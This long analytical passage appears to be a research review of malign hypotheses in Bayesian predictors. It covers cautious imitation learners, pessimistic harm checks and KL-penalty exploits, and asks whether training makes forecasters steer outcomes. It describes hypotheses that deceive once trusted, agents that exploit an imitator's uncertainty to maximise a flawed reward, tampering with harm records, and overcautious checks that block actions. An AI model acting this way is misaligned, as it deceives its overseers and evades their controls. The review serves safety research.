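Most regret bounds also assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. That is hard to believe when the predictor's world contains people, their computers and perhaps other predictors. Kosoy points out that if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation can finish. The usual alternative is a bound that allows for an imperfect best hypothesis, but it includes a loss that grows in proportion to time and to that hypothesis's distance from the truth. If the distance is a total variation distance, this is the same penalty as in the illustration, and more data will not reduce it.

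*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses hypotheses that give a set of possible probability distributions for each action. The actual distribution can be a different member of that set each time, even one chosen by an adversary to hurt the agent. One example in the paper is a household robot that can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move but may have only a range of possibilities for how people behave. Their behaviour may also depend on what the robot did earlier. This approach would suit a predictor that knew roughly how its readers might respond but had no exact reaction function.

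The benchmark for regret is the best result that the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose approach A succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and approach B succeeds with probability 0.5. B has the better guarantee, so an agent that always recommends B has no regret, even if A would have succeeded with probability 0.9. Kosoy's 2019 assumptions are similar in that they also specify only a minimum.

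Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds on regret that together identify which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. For one standard problem with a finite number of states, their upper bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier one grew with its two-thirds power. Over a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000, although the bounds also differ in other terms. Appel and Kosoy do not show that a computer could run their method in a reasonable time.

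Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a fast method for a special case. Their learner repeatedly chooses a point in a ball and observes an outcome in another ball, and linear equations restrict the average outcome. In the simplest version, the learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each choice. It makes the choice with the best guaranteed reward, and widens the estimate whenever the results fall outside it. In a refined version, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. They also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so these almost certainly have no fast method. They describe the work as a small step towards what alignment needs.

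Both results would help a predictor whose hypotheses were all slightly wrong. Neither can replace the missing theorem for the 2019 design, because in both the learner calculates its reward from its actions and observations. A research team's document doesn't come with a reward. If it did, the designers could train an agent to increase that reward directly and would have less reason to build one that only predicts.

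## Deferring to humans when hypotheses disagree, and changing the prior

A designer can aim for a learner that imitates a person and rarely causes anything the person wouldn't have caused, which is a more modest goal than a regret bound for an agent that never sees utility. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such a learner. When its leading hypotheses disagree about what the person would do, it tends to let the person decide.

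Earlier theorems about imitation covered only settings that restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues' results also apply to settings that never restart, where some mistakes can be permanent.

### One step of the cautious learner

The learner keeps a hypothesis if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the heavier ones, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each possible action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it, and takes that action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person to act instead.

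Suppose the learner stands in for a member of the research team who chooses each day's task. Three hypotheses about that person remain, and α is 0.003. The learner keeps all three, because even the lightest has a tenth of the combined weight. On the day the malign hypothesis starts to deceive, they predict the following:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Run the experiment | Write the introduction | Run an unfamiliar script |
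|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| True | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mistaken but harmless | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.10, so the learner asks the person with probability 0.90 and never runs the script. An ordinary predictor that samples from the weighted average would run it with probability 0.54. If the learner asks and the person runs the experiment, Bayes' rule cuts the malign hypothesis's weight from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the true one's from 0.3 to 0.7. On earlier days, when the malign hypothesis copied the true one, the lowest probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0, so the learner asked with probability 0.10.

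A malign hypothesis can therefore stop the learner from acting, but it can't make the learner do something the true hypothesis rules out. It can still bias choices between actions the true hypothesis allows. Suppose the person would choose approach A with probability 0.6 and approach B, the dead end, with probability 0.4. If the malign hypothesis predicts 0.2 and 0.8, the learner picks A with probability 0.2, picks B with probability 0.4, and otherwise asks the person. Including the person's answers, the team chooses B 56 percent of the time instead of 40 percent.

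### What the theorems guarantee

The protection depends on the learner never dropping the true hypothesis. The weights add up to 1, so the learner always keeps any hypothesis whose weight is at least α. The true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck, but 1 divided by its weight never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 percent chance of ever growing a hundredfold. In the example, the true hypothesis's weight would have to fall from 0.3 to below 0.003 before the learner could drop it, so the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 percent. In general, the chance is at most α divided by the true hypothesis's starting weight w.

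Cohen and colleagues also limit how often the learner asks. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The probability of asking must therefore shrink towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether. For instance, if it asked with probability 1/√t on day t, the cubes would have a finite sum but the expected number of questions would grow forever.

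This limit is extremely loose. In a toy test, the learner chose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, starting with about half a million hypotheses about their human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. With equal starting weights, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The last theorem shows that, for a run of a given length, the probability that the learner causes an event approaches zero as the probability that the person would cause it approaches zero, provided the learner keeps the true hypothesis. But the upper bound on the learner's probability shrinks very slowly. In the team's example of a year of daily choices, the bound is less than 1 only if the person's probability is below about 10 to the power of −48,000.

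A cruder argument gives a better guarantee over short periods. If the person would take an action with probability p, the probability that the learner takes it unaided is at most p, and so is the probability that the learner asks the person, who then takes it. The total is at most 2p, which is zero if the person would never take the action. Each step can therefore at most double the probability of any course of events compared with the person acting alone, so ten steps can multiply it by at most 1,024.

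All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic. The designers must also estimate that hypothesis's weight to set α, and there is no general method for doing so.

### A million questions, or 10³⁰

Cohen presented the learner as an answer to malign hypotheses in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the discussion, Paul Christiano objected that it might have to ask a human far too often. If a million hypotheses have equal weight and each false one departs from the truth on a different decision, nearly every decision produces a disagreement. Each answer eliminates only one hypothesis, so the learner needs about a million answers.

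Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would fail much sooner. At least half of them, for example, would probably fail to predict a given paragraph of text. Only hypotheses capable of predicting well would survive, so the number of questions would depend on how heavily the malign ones among them outweighed the true one.

Kosoy sketched a calculation for yes-or-no decisions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, and the true one has a weight of at least δ. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It acts only if all the remaining hypotheses agree or if one answer leads by more than ε, so the malign ones can't decide the outcome. Otherwise, it asks a human. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more.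 The learner asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, or about 1,010 if ε is a thousandth and δ is a millionth.

Christiano accepted this calculation but expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ when people's choices are partly random, which would mean about a million here. He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If hypotheses are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits between the true one and a malign one would not be surprising. The learner would then need to ask at least 10³⁰ questions. It would also need an α below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it might have to compare the predictions of about 10³⁰ hypotheses at every step.

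Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to stop a malign hypothesis, even one with a lot of weight, so the problem requires a large number of them. Christiano answered that if one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs at most as long as the true one, because anyone can pad a short program with arbitrary bits. Cohen conceded this but doubted that the malign hypotheses would spread out their deceptions to exhaust the people answering questions, because whichever deceived first would lose its weight and only the others would benefit.

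They also disagreed about whether malign programs are shorter than benign ones. Cohen guessed that they are longer, because a malign program has to work out the truth and also decide when to deceive. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither had a proof. The learner's usefulness depends on the answer, because it affects how many questions humans would have to answer, and a research team could perhaps answer a thousand but not 10³⁰.

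### Judging harm by the most pessimistic hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set of kept hypotheses to check the safety of another system's actions. The check calculates the probability of harm under each kept hypothesis and blocks the action if the highest probability exceeds a limit. For a permitted chance of failure δ, if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest probability is never lower than the true probability of harm, whatever the action and however long the system runs. This is because the highest probability can't be lower than the true one when the true hypothesis is in the set.

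This check is stricter than one that averages the hypotheses. In the earlier example of a disastrous document, the averaging check failed once the malign program was about 17 bits shorter than the true one. The pessimistic check would still use the true hypothesis's figure of 0.9 and block the document, as long as α was small enough to keep that hypothesis.

The drawback is that any retained hypothesis can block an action on its own. If a malign hypothesis predicts disaster from every document based on approach A, the check blocks them all, and nobody gets the evidence that would refute it. If it predicts disaster for every approach except B, the team could end up choosing B. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest having a human mentor demonstrate harmless actions.

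They tested the check on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which exploded if a payout was too high. An agent had up to 25 pulls to learn which levers paid well. With a small α, the check rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few levers, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as an averaging check. Even a perfect check can allow too much risk if its limit is loose, because a 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

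Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the check can rely on the single hypothesis with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. They don't calculate how much data is enough. The result also wouldn't cover a hypothesis that behaves differently on one chosen day, because such a hypothesis doesn't describe a fixed source.

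The pessimistic check may also help with tampering. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when somebody records harm. The data can't distinguish them as long as the records are accurate, but with a small enough α the check very probably keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the check can block the first attempt to tamper.

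### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

Developers often take a trained predictor and improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's actions, of the logarithm of the action's probability under the new system divided by its probability under the original. If the new system always does something that the original would do one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the new system has any chance of doing something that the original would never do, the divergence is infinite.

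Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty can fail when the original is a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator is uncertain what a person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do. Suppose the person would never run the script, but the imitator gives it a 1 percent chance. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

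Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. Any hypothesis about the person has an altered version that adds an instruction to start maximising the reward after the first event of some new kind. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the altered version has about a millionth of the original's weight. It keeps that relative weight until the event happens, because the two make the same predictions until then. The agent can then switch to maximising the reward for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. This could be disastrous if the reward is flawed.

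The altered hypothesis is much like the malign one in the earlier examples, but it needs very little weight to cause harm, because the agent is searching for behaviour that the penalty allows. More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A limit on total variation distance would work even worse than the KL penalty, because the only actions it makes more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

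They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent based on it played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent's divergence from the original model over a whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. It learned to say nothing, because the student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a middling reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and further silence added little. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the agent's 85 percent of the time with the 10-nat limit and 89 percent with the 20-nat limit.

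An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do what the original would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because neither the model nor the training was powerful enough.

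The theorem doesn't apply directly to a predictor that only samples documents, because it doesn't search for a high reward. But if the research team sampled a million documents and kept the one that an automatic grader rated highest, that search could find a document to which the predictor had given only a one-in-a-million chance.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious learner instead. As long as the cautious learner keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The agent's divergence from it is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, and is infinite if the agent might do something the person would never do. Sometimes the agent would have no acceptable action, so it would have to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test this remedy because nobody knows how to compute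 the cautious learner efficiently.

### The case that imitation is probably safe

Cohen's results make imitation look fragile when somebody optimises against it, but Cohen thinks imitation alone is much less dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did gain it. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans extremely badly, even though it was trained to imitate them well.

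This is a good reason to demand detailed arguments from anyone who predicts such a disaster. But nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so the data can't show what a person would do with that chance. A system can also imitate well for years and then fail once. And the argument is about extinction, so it doesn't rule out smaller harms in the team's documents.

Cohen and Hutter also answer Christiano's argument. They argue that a simpler hypothesis would leave out the manipulators and draw the data directly from the collection of important and exploitable worlds that the manipulators choose from. It would get the same advantage from considering only important worlds, and its predictions would never be deceptive. They add that finding the team's data within a world takes as many bits for the manipulators as for an honest predictor.

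Whether their hypothesis is shorter depends on how many bits it takes to define "important and exploitable". The direct hypothesis has to contain that definition, which may be far longer than the laws of a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out for themselves. Cohen and Hutter reply that intelligent beings wouldn't automatically carry out such a scheme, because it would take a lot of resources and they could never check that it had worked. A program that made sure they did would need extra bits. This objection is serious, but nobody has calculated how many extra bits the program would need.

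### A prior that mixes simplicity with ease of computation

More data won't reduce a malign hypothesis's advantage before it deceives, but a different prior might. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggests one that generates hypotheses in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often produces very large numbers.
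3. Build a simple machine with n internal states and random rules for moving between them.
4. Feed the program's output into the machine. What comes out is the data.

The program represents the laws of physics, which should be short to describe but may take enormous computation to run. The machine represents the bridge rules, which turn the state of the world into what the predictor observes. These rules may be complicated to describe but should be easy to compute, like the rule that turns the magnetic state of a hard drive into text.

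Under the universal prior, a malign program can gain an advantage by having much shorter bridge rules than the true program. Under Kosoy's prior, every hypothesis gets a large random machine, so shorter bridge rules give much less of an advantage. Kosoy conjectures that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would then reach similar conclusions, and thinks this could become a theorem. The change affects the prior's probabilities only by a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore, but the whole advantage of a malign hypothesis may also be a constant factor.

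Christiano had considered a similar prior and found a loophole. A very short program can run every possible program, and the bridge rules could then pick out whichever output fitted the data. Kosoy answered that the random machine is very unlikely to contain the right rules. Picking out a 100-bit program requires roughly 100 particular states, and a random machine with 10,000 states has about a 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ chance of containing them. The universal prior gives the 100-bit program a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so using the loophole makes the hypothesis much less likely.

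Christiano still worried that any remaining flaw in the prior would give manipulators something to exploit. Kosoy thought many flaws would be harmless, because a flaw that favoured certain universes would tend to favour manipulators interested in similar universes, and those manipulators would have less reason to target ours. Christiano preferred a predictor that could match the manipulators' reasoning. If they could work out that some decisions matter more than others, the predictor should work that out too and take it into account.

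### Describing the world from outside

Kosoy's more ambitious proposal is infra-Bayesian physicalism. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can allow a range of probabilities instead of specifying exact ones. "Physicalism" means that a hypothesis describes the universe as a whole, not the stream of observations that reaches one agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this with ordinary science, where a theory is simple if its equations for particles or fields are simple, even though equations for the colours at each point on a person's retina would be very complicated.

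A physicalist hypothesis also describes which computations the universe runs. The agent is a computation, so it can ask whether a universe runs its program and what the program observes there. The hypothesis therefore needs no bits to specify the agent's location. In the earlier rough estimate, the malign program led by 118 bits, which included a 246-bit advantage from location. Without that advantage, it would trail by 128 bits.

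That calculation illustrates the aim but doesn't prove that the approach works. A simple universe whose inhabitants run a copy of the agent could still explain the agent's observations well, so someone would have to show that such universes get little weight. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also describes a "bizarre constraint" that Kosoy's framework put on what a physicalist agent could value, although a later note there reports a seemingly satisfactory solution. The regret bounds proved for infra-Bayesian learners concern much simpler problems and don't show that a physicalist prior is free of malign hypotheses.

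### Leaving simulations out

The most direct change to the prior would be to give no weight to hypotheses in which somebody is simulating the predictor. Kosoy's protocol Physicalist Superimitation includes a related filter. For each hypothesis, the AI would identify all the agents in the universe and look for its user, the agent with whom it shares a short, tight causal loop. It would discard the hypothesis if it found no user or more than one. A designer could try to add a rule that also discards any hypothesis in which another agent is simulating the user's world.

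Such a rule is hard to state. A real predictor runs on a computer, and people choose much of what it sees, so a rule that excludes hypotheses in which an intelligent agent arranges the observations would exclude the true hypothesis. The theorems about cautious learners would then no longer apply, because they all require the true hypothesis to have some weight.

The rule would also have to be almost perfect to work on its own. If it removed all but a millionth of the malign weight, it would reduce a 118-bit lead by only 20 bits, and malign hypotheses would still have nearly all the weight. The same rule could be enough if a physicalist prior had already removed most of the lead.

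Kosoy also suggests a way to avoid listing what the prior should exclude. The AI would infer the user's aims and beliefs from their behaviour, then judge outcomes by those beliefs. If the user would give little weight to malign simulators after careful thought, so would the AI. The difficulty would then be working out what a person believes about questions they may never have considered. Kosoy describes the protocol only informally, and hopes for a guarantee of safety but has not proved one.

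## Whether ordinary training produces predictors that steer

Researchers can't yet tell how much weight a trained predictor gives to malign hypotheses, but they can test whether it steers, meaning that it chooses forecasts for their effects on the outcome. In the worked example, the best-scoring forecast is a false one, that the research team is certain to keep its approach, because the team becomes easier to predict when it hears this. Training doesn't always find the best-scoring answer, and researchers disagree about whether a system trained only to predict would learn to give it.

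### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski dramatised the disagreement in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, posted on 15 October 2019. In the story, people argue about a machine that makes predictions on request. An intern points out that several answers might each come true once announced, so the machine would somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what happened, and that the answers might keep changing without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a market of competing forecasters. Demski later wrote that the ending was partly meant to suggest that nobody had got it right.

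Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor would have no reason to treat its own forecasts specially. Its model of the world might include a machine that makes good forecasts, but it would model that machine like any other object. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how such a system could go wrong.

Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. If a predictor's data included enough about itself, it would have to both make predictions and model the machine that makes them. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler than using separate machinery, and the predictor would then identify itself with the machine in its model. Maxwell compared this to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code.

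Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the answer depended on whether forecasts could affect the data used to grade them. If they could, a model that happened to find self-consistent answers would score well because its forecasts came true, and training would favour it. Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't learn to find such answers.

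Demski added that deliberate and accidental prophecy are hard to separate. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make them more regular still. This process arrives at a self-consistent forecast even though neither the person nor the training algorithm is searching for one.

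### What each training rule rewards

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, work out where several training rules lead. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that would have reduced its loss on the latest examples. In the worked example, a forecast of p leads to a true probability of 0.2 + 0.5p. Let y be 1 if the team abandons its approach and 0 if it doesn't. Once y is known, the slope of the squared error is

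2(p − y).

This slope treats y as fixed, even though the forecast influenced it. On average y equals 0.2 + 0.5p, so the average slope is

2(p − 0.2 − 0.5p) = p − 0.4.

Training therefore raises forecasts below 0.4, lowers forecasts above it, and settles at the self-consistent answer.

Other rules take account of the forecast's effect on the outcome. Reinforcement learning can try different forecasts and make the ones that scored well more likely. The expected loss for a forecast p is 0.2 + 0.1p, so lower forecasts do better and training moves p towards 0. A search over training settings has the same bias if the developer judges each candidate by its total loss on live forecasts.

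| How the developers train | Forecast it leads to |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on past months when nobody heard a forecast | 0.3 |
| Gradient descent on the outcomes of live forecasts | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the scores of live forecasts | 0 |
| Keeping whichever version has the lowest live loss | Towards 0 |

The team and the scoring rule are the same in every row, so both sides of the dispute are right about some kinds of training. People who expect steering are thinking of training that compares the results of different forecasts, while people who don't are thinking of gradient descent, especially on a fixed record. Gradient descent also discourages a predictor from making a bad forecast now to make later ones easier, because the bad forecast increases the current loss and the gradient doesn't include the later benefit.

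The economist's market falls between these cases. Treutlein and Hudson show that a market's forecast will be close to self-consistent if each trader has little influence on it. For the team's question, ten equally influential traders scored by squared error would settle on about 0.39, while a single trader would announce 0.

Kosoy, commenting on Maxwell's post, showed that a predictor can change what people do even if it assumes that its forecasts have no effect. In the example, a prediction of A comes true 99 percent of the time, and a prediction of B always comes true. The predictor estimates how often A happens and predicts A that often. Each round then produces slightly fewer As than the predictor expected, so in the limit the predictor always predicts B.

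This drift is extremely slow because each new outcome has less effect on the estimate as the record grows. The record would have to become about 10³⁰ times as long to halve the estimate for A. If people followed a prediction of A only half the time, the record would only have to become four times as long. The direction of the drift depends on how people respond, not on which outcome is easier to predict.

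All of this concerns what training rewards on the questions it covers. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the finished model may pursue a different objective on new questions. Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise without developers deliberately training for it:

- The model may learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, may favour systems that steer.
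- A model trained only on history may generalise badly once its forecasts can affect events.
- Developers may come to build powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

The first and third possibilities are the main gaps in the reassuring argument, because they could arise even in training on a fixed record.

### Adding an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests of whether a learning algorithm exploits its influence on its own future data. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate forecast is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness on the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the first number's whole variance from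 the error on the next round.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, staying near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' training settings. With large populations, this often produced learners that gave the false forecast, even though the scoring rule hadn't changed and each learner still trained by gradient descent between replacements.

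The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point now but loses a point on the next round, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should have defected. They did so without the outer loop, but adding population-based training as the outer loop often produced agents that cooperated.

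This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every single round, so it can't have been rewarding long-term results directly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous round, which raised its current reward. The selection process then credits the agent's current policy with the benefit of its past cooperation.

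The same correlation can mislead an algorithm that has no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated most of the time. But Krueger and colleagues had to start it with a particular memory and state, and without a setup of this kind it always learned to defect. The result shows that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence about how often the failure would occur in practice.

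Their last environment was a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article a reader would click. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and those who liked the top article were more likely to return. In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of reader types also changed faster, and typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

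The outer loop led to less change in the audience than ordinary training did when the recommender's accuracy was low, and to more change only when accuracy was above about 60 percent. A weak model may therefore pass a test for steering because it can't yet exploit its influence. The 60 percent figure has no wider significance, because it comes from a tiny network in an environment that Krueger and colleagues call extremely crude. The main pattern also required the audience's makeup to change faster than individual readers' interests.

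They tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any influence it had. In the first two tests, this swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without the outer loop. Swapping didn't help with the news service, perhaps because the copies developed different audiences and so needed different recommendations.

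Large language models also go through an outer loop whenever developers compare versions and keep the best. Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not compare versions by their errors on live forecasts. The experiments don't show how strong the effect would be with only a few versions and a few rounds of selection.

### Language models graded on real events

Developers now train language models to forecast real events. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, only information from before each event, then rewarded its forecasts with a proper scoring rule once the outcome was known. Training improved the model's squared-error score by 27 percent and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed a related model with seven times as many parameters, including on questions from the forecasting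 site Metaculus.

*FutureWorld* (2026) runs the same kind of training on events that haven't happened yet. It stores each forecast with the steps that led to it, waits for the outcome, then assigns the reward and updates the model. Three open-source agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

Both systems use reinforcement learning, which in the worked example leads to the false forecast of 0. This happens only if people act on the forecasts made during training in ways that affect the outcomes. If nobody does, the honest forecast scores best, and training on rewards is as safe in this respect as training on old data. Live training would become riskier if a popular forecasting service trained on its own customers' questions.

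The influence would also have to be fairly strong. In the worked example, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by five. If the same change raised the true probability by only a tenth of a point, and the self-consistent answer was still 0.4, the best-scoring report would be about 0.399. Its expected loss would be lower than that of the self-consistent answer by roughly one millionth, a difference that would be very hard to detect among random outcomes in training. With the original influence, the false forecast's advantage is 0.04, and a developer comparing two versions would probably notice it after about 400 graded forecasts from each.

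The improvements in these two projects are good evidence that language models can learn to forecast from live outcomes. They don't rule out steering, because a forecast that steers the outcome can also be almost exactly right.

Other work trains models on people's reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns models that learn from users who have sorted themselves by politics. A model rewarded for people's approval can obviously earn it by influencing them, so even strong effects in these settings wouldn't settle the dispute over whether rewarding predictors for accuracy alone has similar results.

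### Forecasts about the predictor itself

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* reports that Maxwell's prize, which had grown to $110, went to a commenter called Bunthut, who argued that even a crude belief about how predictors behave could make itself true. Suppose the research team's predictor has learned that machines like it always give the self-consistent answer that favours approach B. When the team asks how likely it is to choose approach A, the predictor has to estimate what answer the team will hear, which it predicts will be 5 percent. A team that hears 5 percent chooses A with probability 0.05, so the predictor answers 5 percent and is right. Its belief about such machines is then also right, so no later outcome will correct it.

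A related effect may already occur in language models. According to *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, pretraining on text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned, and synthetic text about good AI makes them more aligned. A model learns from such text how AI systems tend to behave. When a user addresses it as an AI assistant, its prediction of what an assistant would say is also its own behaviour.

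Unlike the forecasts in the Predict-O-Matic story, this effect doesn't depend on anyone reading a prediction and reacting to it, and the model gets no reward for making the prediction come true. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset is enough to produce it. The effect is therefore not evidence that predictors choose answers for their consequences, but it does show that removing all feedback from training wouldn't prevent every kind of self-fulfilling prediction.

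Bunthut's argument requires only a general belief about machines of a certain kind, and current models seem to have beliefs like that about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found in nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model. The largest models did no better. Training on records of a model's behaviour helped only narrowly and also changed the behaviour the model was learning to describe.

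These findings are evidence against Hubinger's picture, at least for now, because a model that had merged its self-description with its own machinery should have more information about itself than about assistants in general. But they don't rule out steering, because the outer loops in the 2020 experiments produced it in learners that had no self-description.

### Accuracy that depends on how people react

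Medicine has a well-known example of a forecast that depends on what doctors do. As Krueger and colleagues recount, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively, not because asthma protects people from pneumonia. If a hospital had given asthma patients less care because of the forecast, it would have made the forecast false.

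The reverse case, in which doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast of death, is harder to detect because the outcome confirms the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same pattern in lending. A bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant its model classifies as risky, and the extra cost causes the predicted default.

None of these models has to choose its forecasts for their effects, because the people who use a forecast can make it come true even if developers trained the model on old records by ordinary gradient descent. So a self-fulfilling forecast isn't proof of steering. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adds that models may generalise poorly from a sample when their predictions have changed the training data, the test data or both. One of its examples is job training, which makes people more likely to find work.

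### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The evidence so far gives little reason to think that pretraining on fixed text makes current language models steer. It gives good reason to expect steering if developers select models by their scores on live forecasts, those forecasts strongly affect what people do, and the models are capable enough to exploit that effect. There is no direct evidence yet that rewarding a language model for accuracy has taught it to steer.

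A decisive experiment would train copies of one language model in the different ways listed in the table, on questions whose answers affect a group of readers. The researchers would first show some readers randomly chosen probabilities and measure how they react. They could then choose questions for which the unread, self-consistent and best-scoring answers are far apart, such as 0.3, 0.4 and 0. Each copy's answers would show which of the three its training favoured.

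Some questions should have two stable self-consistent answers, for example 0.4 and 0.95, and a probability of 0.35 if nobody hears a forecast. A predictor that drifted with the readers' reactions would move from 0.35 to 0.4. One that steered toward the more predictable outcome would announce 0.95, which has an expected squared error of 0.0475 instead of 0.24. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, so the researchers could tell drift from steering by which one the predictor gave, without relying on forecast errors.

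In the most important test, the researchers would freeze every copy after training and ask it about new readers with different reactions, giving it enough information to work out those reactions. If the copy trained only on a fixed record answered 0.95, or gave false forecasts that made readers easier to predict, that would be strong evidence that ordinary training can produce steering. If only the copies trained on live scores did so, the mathematician in Demski's story would be right about gradient descent on old data, at least for models of that size. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with more capable models, because less capable ones might lack the skill needed to steer.
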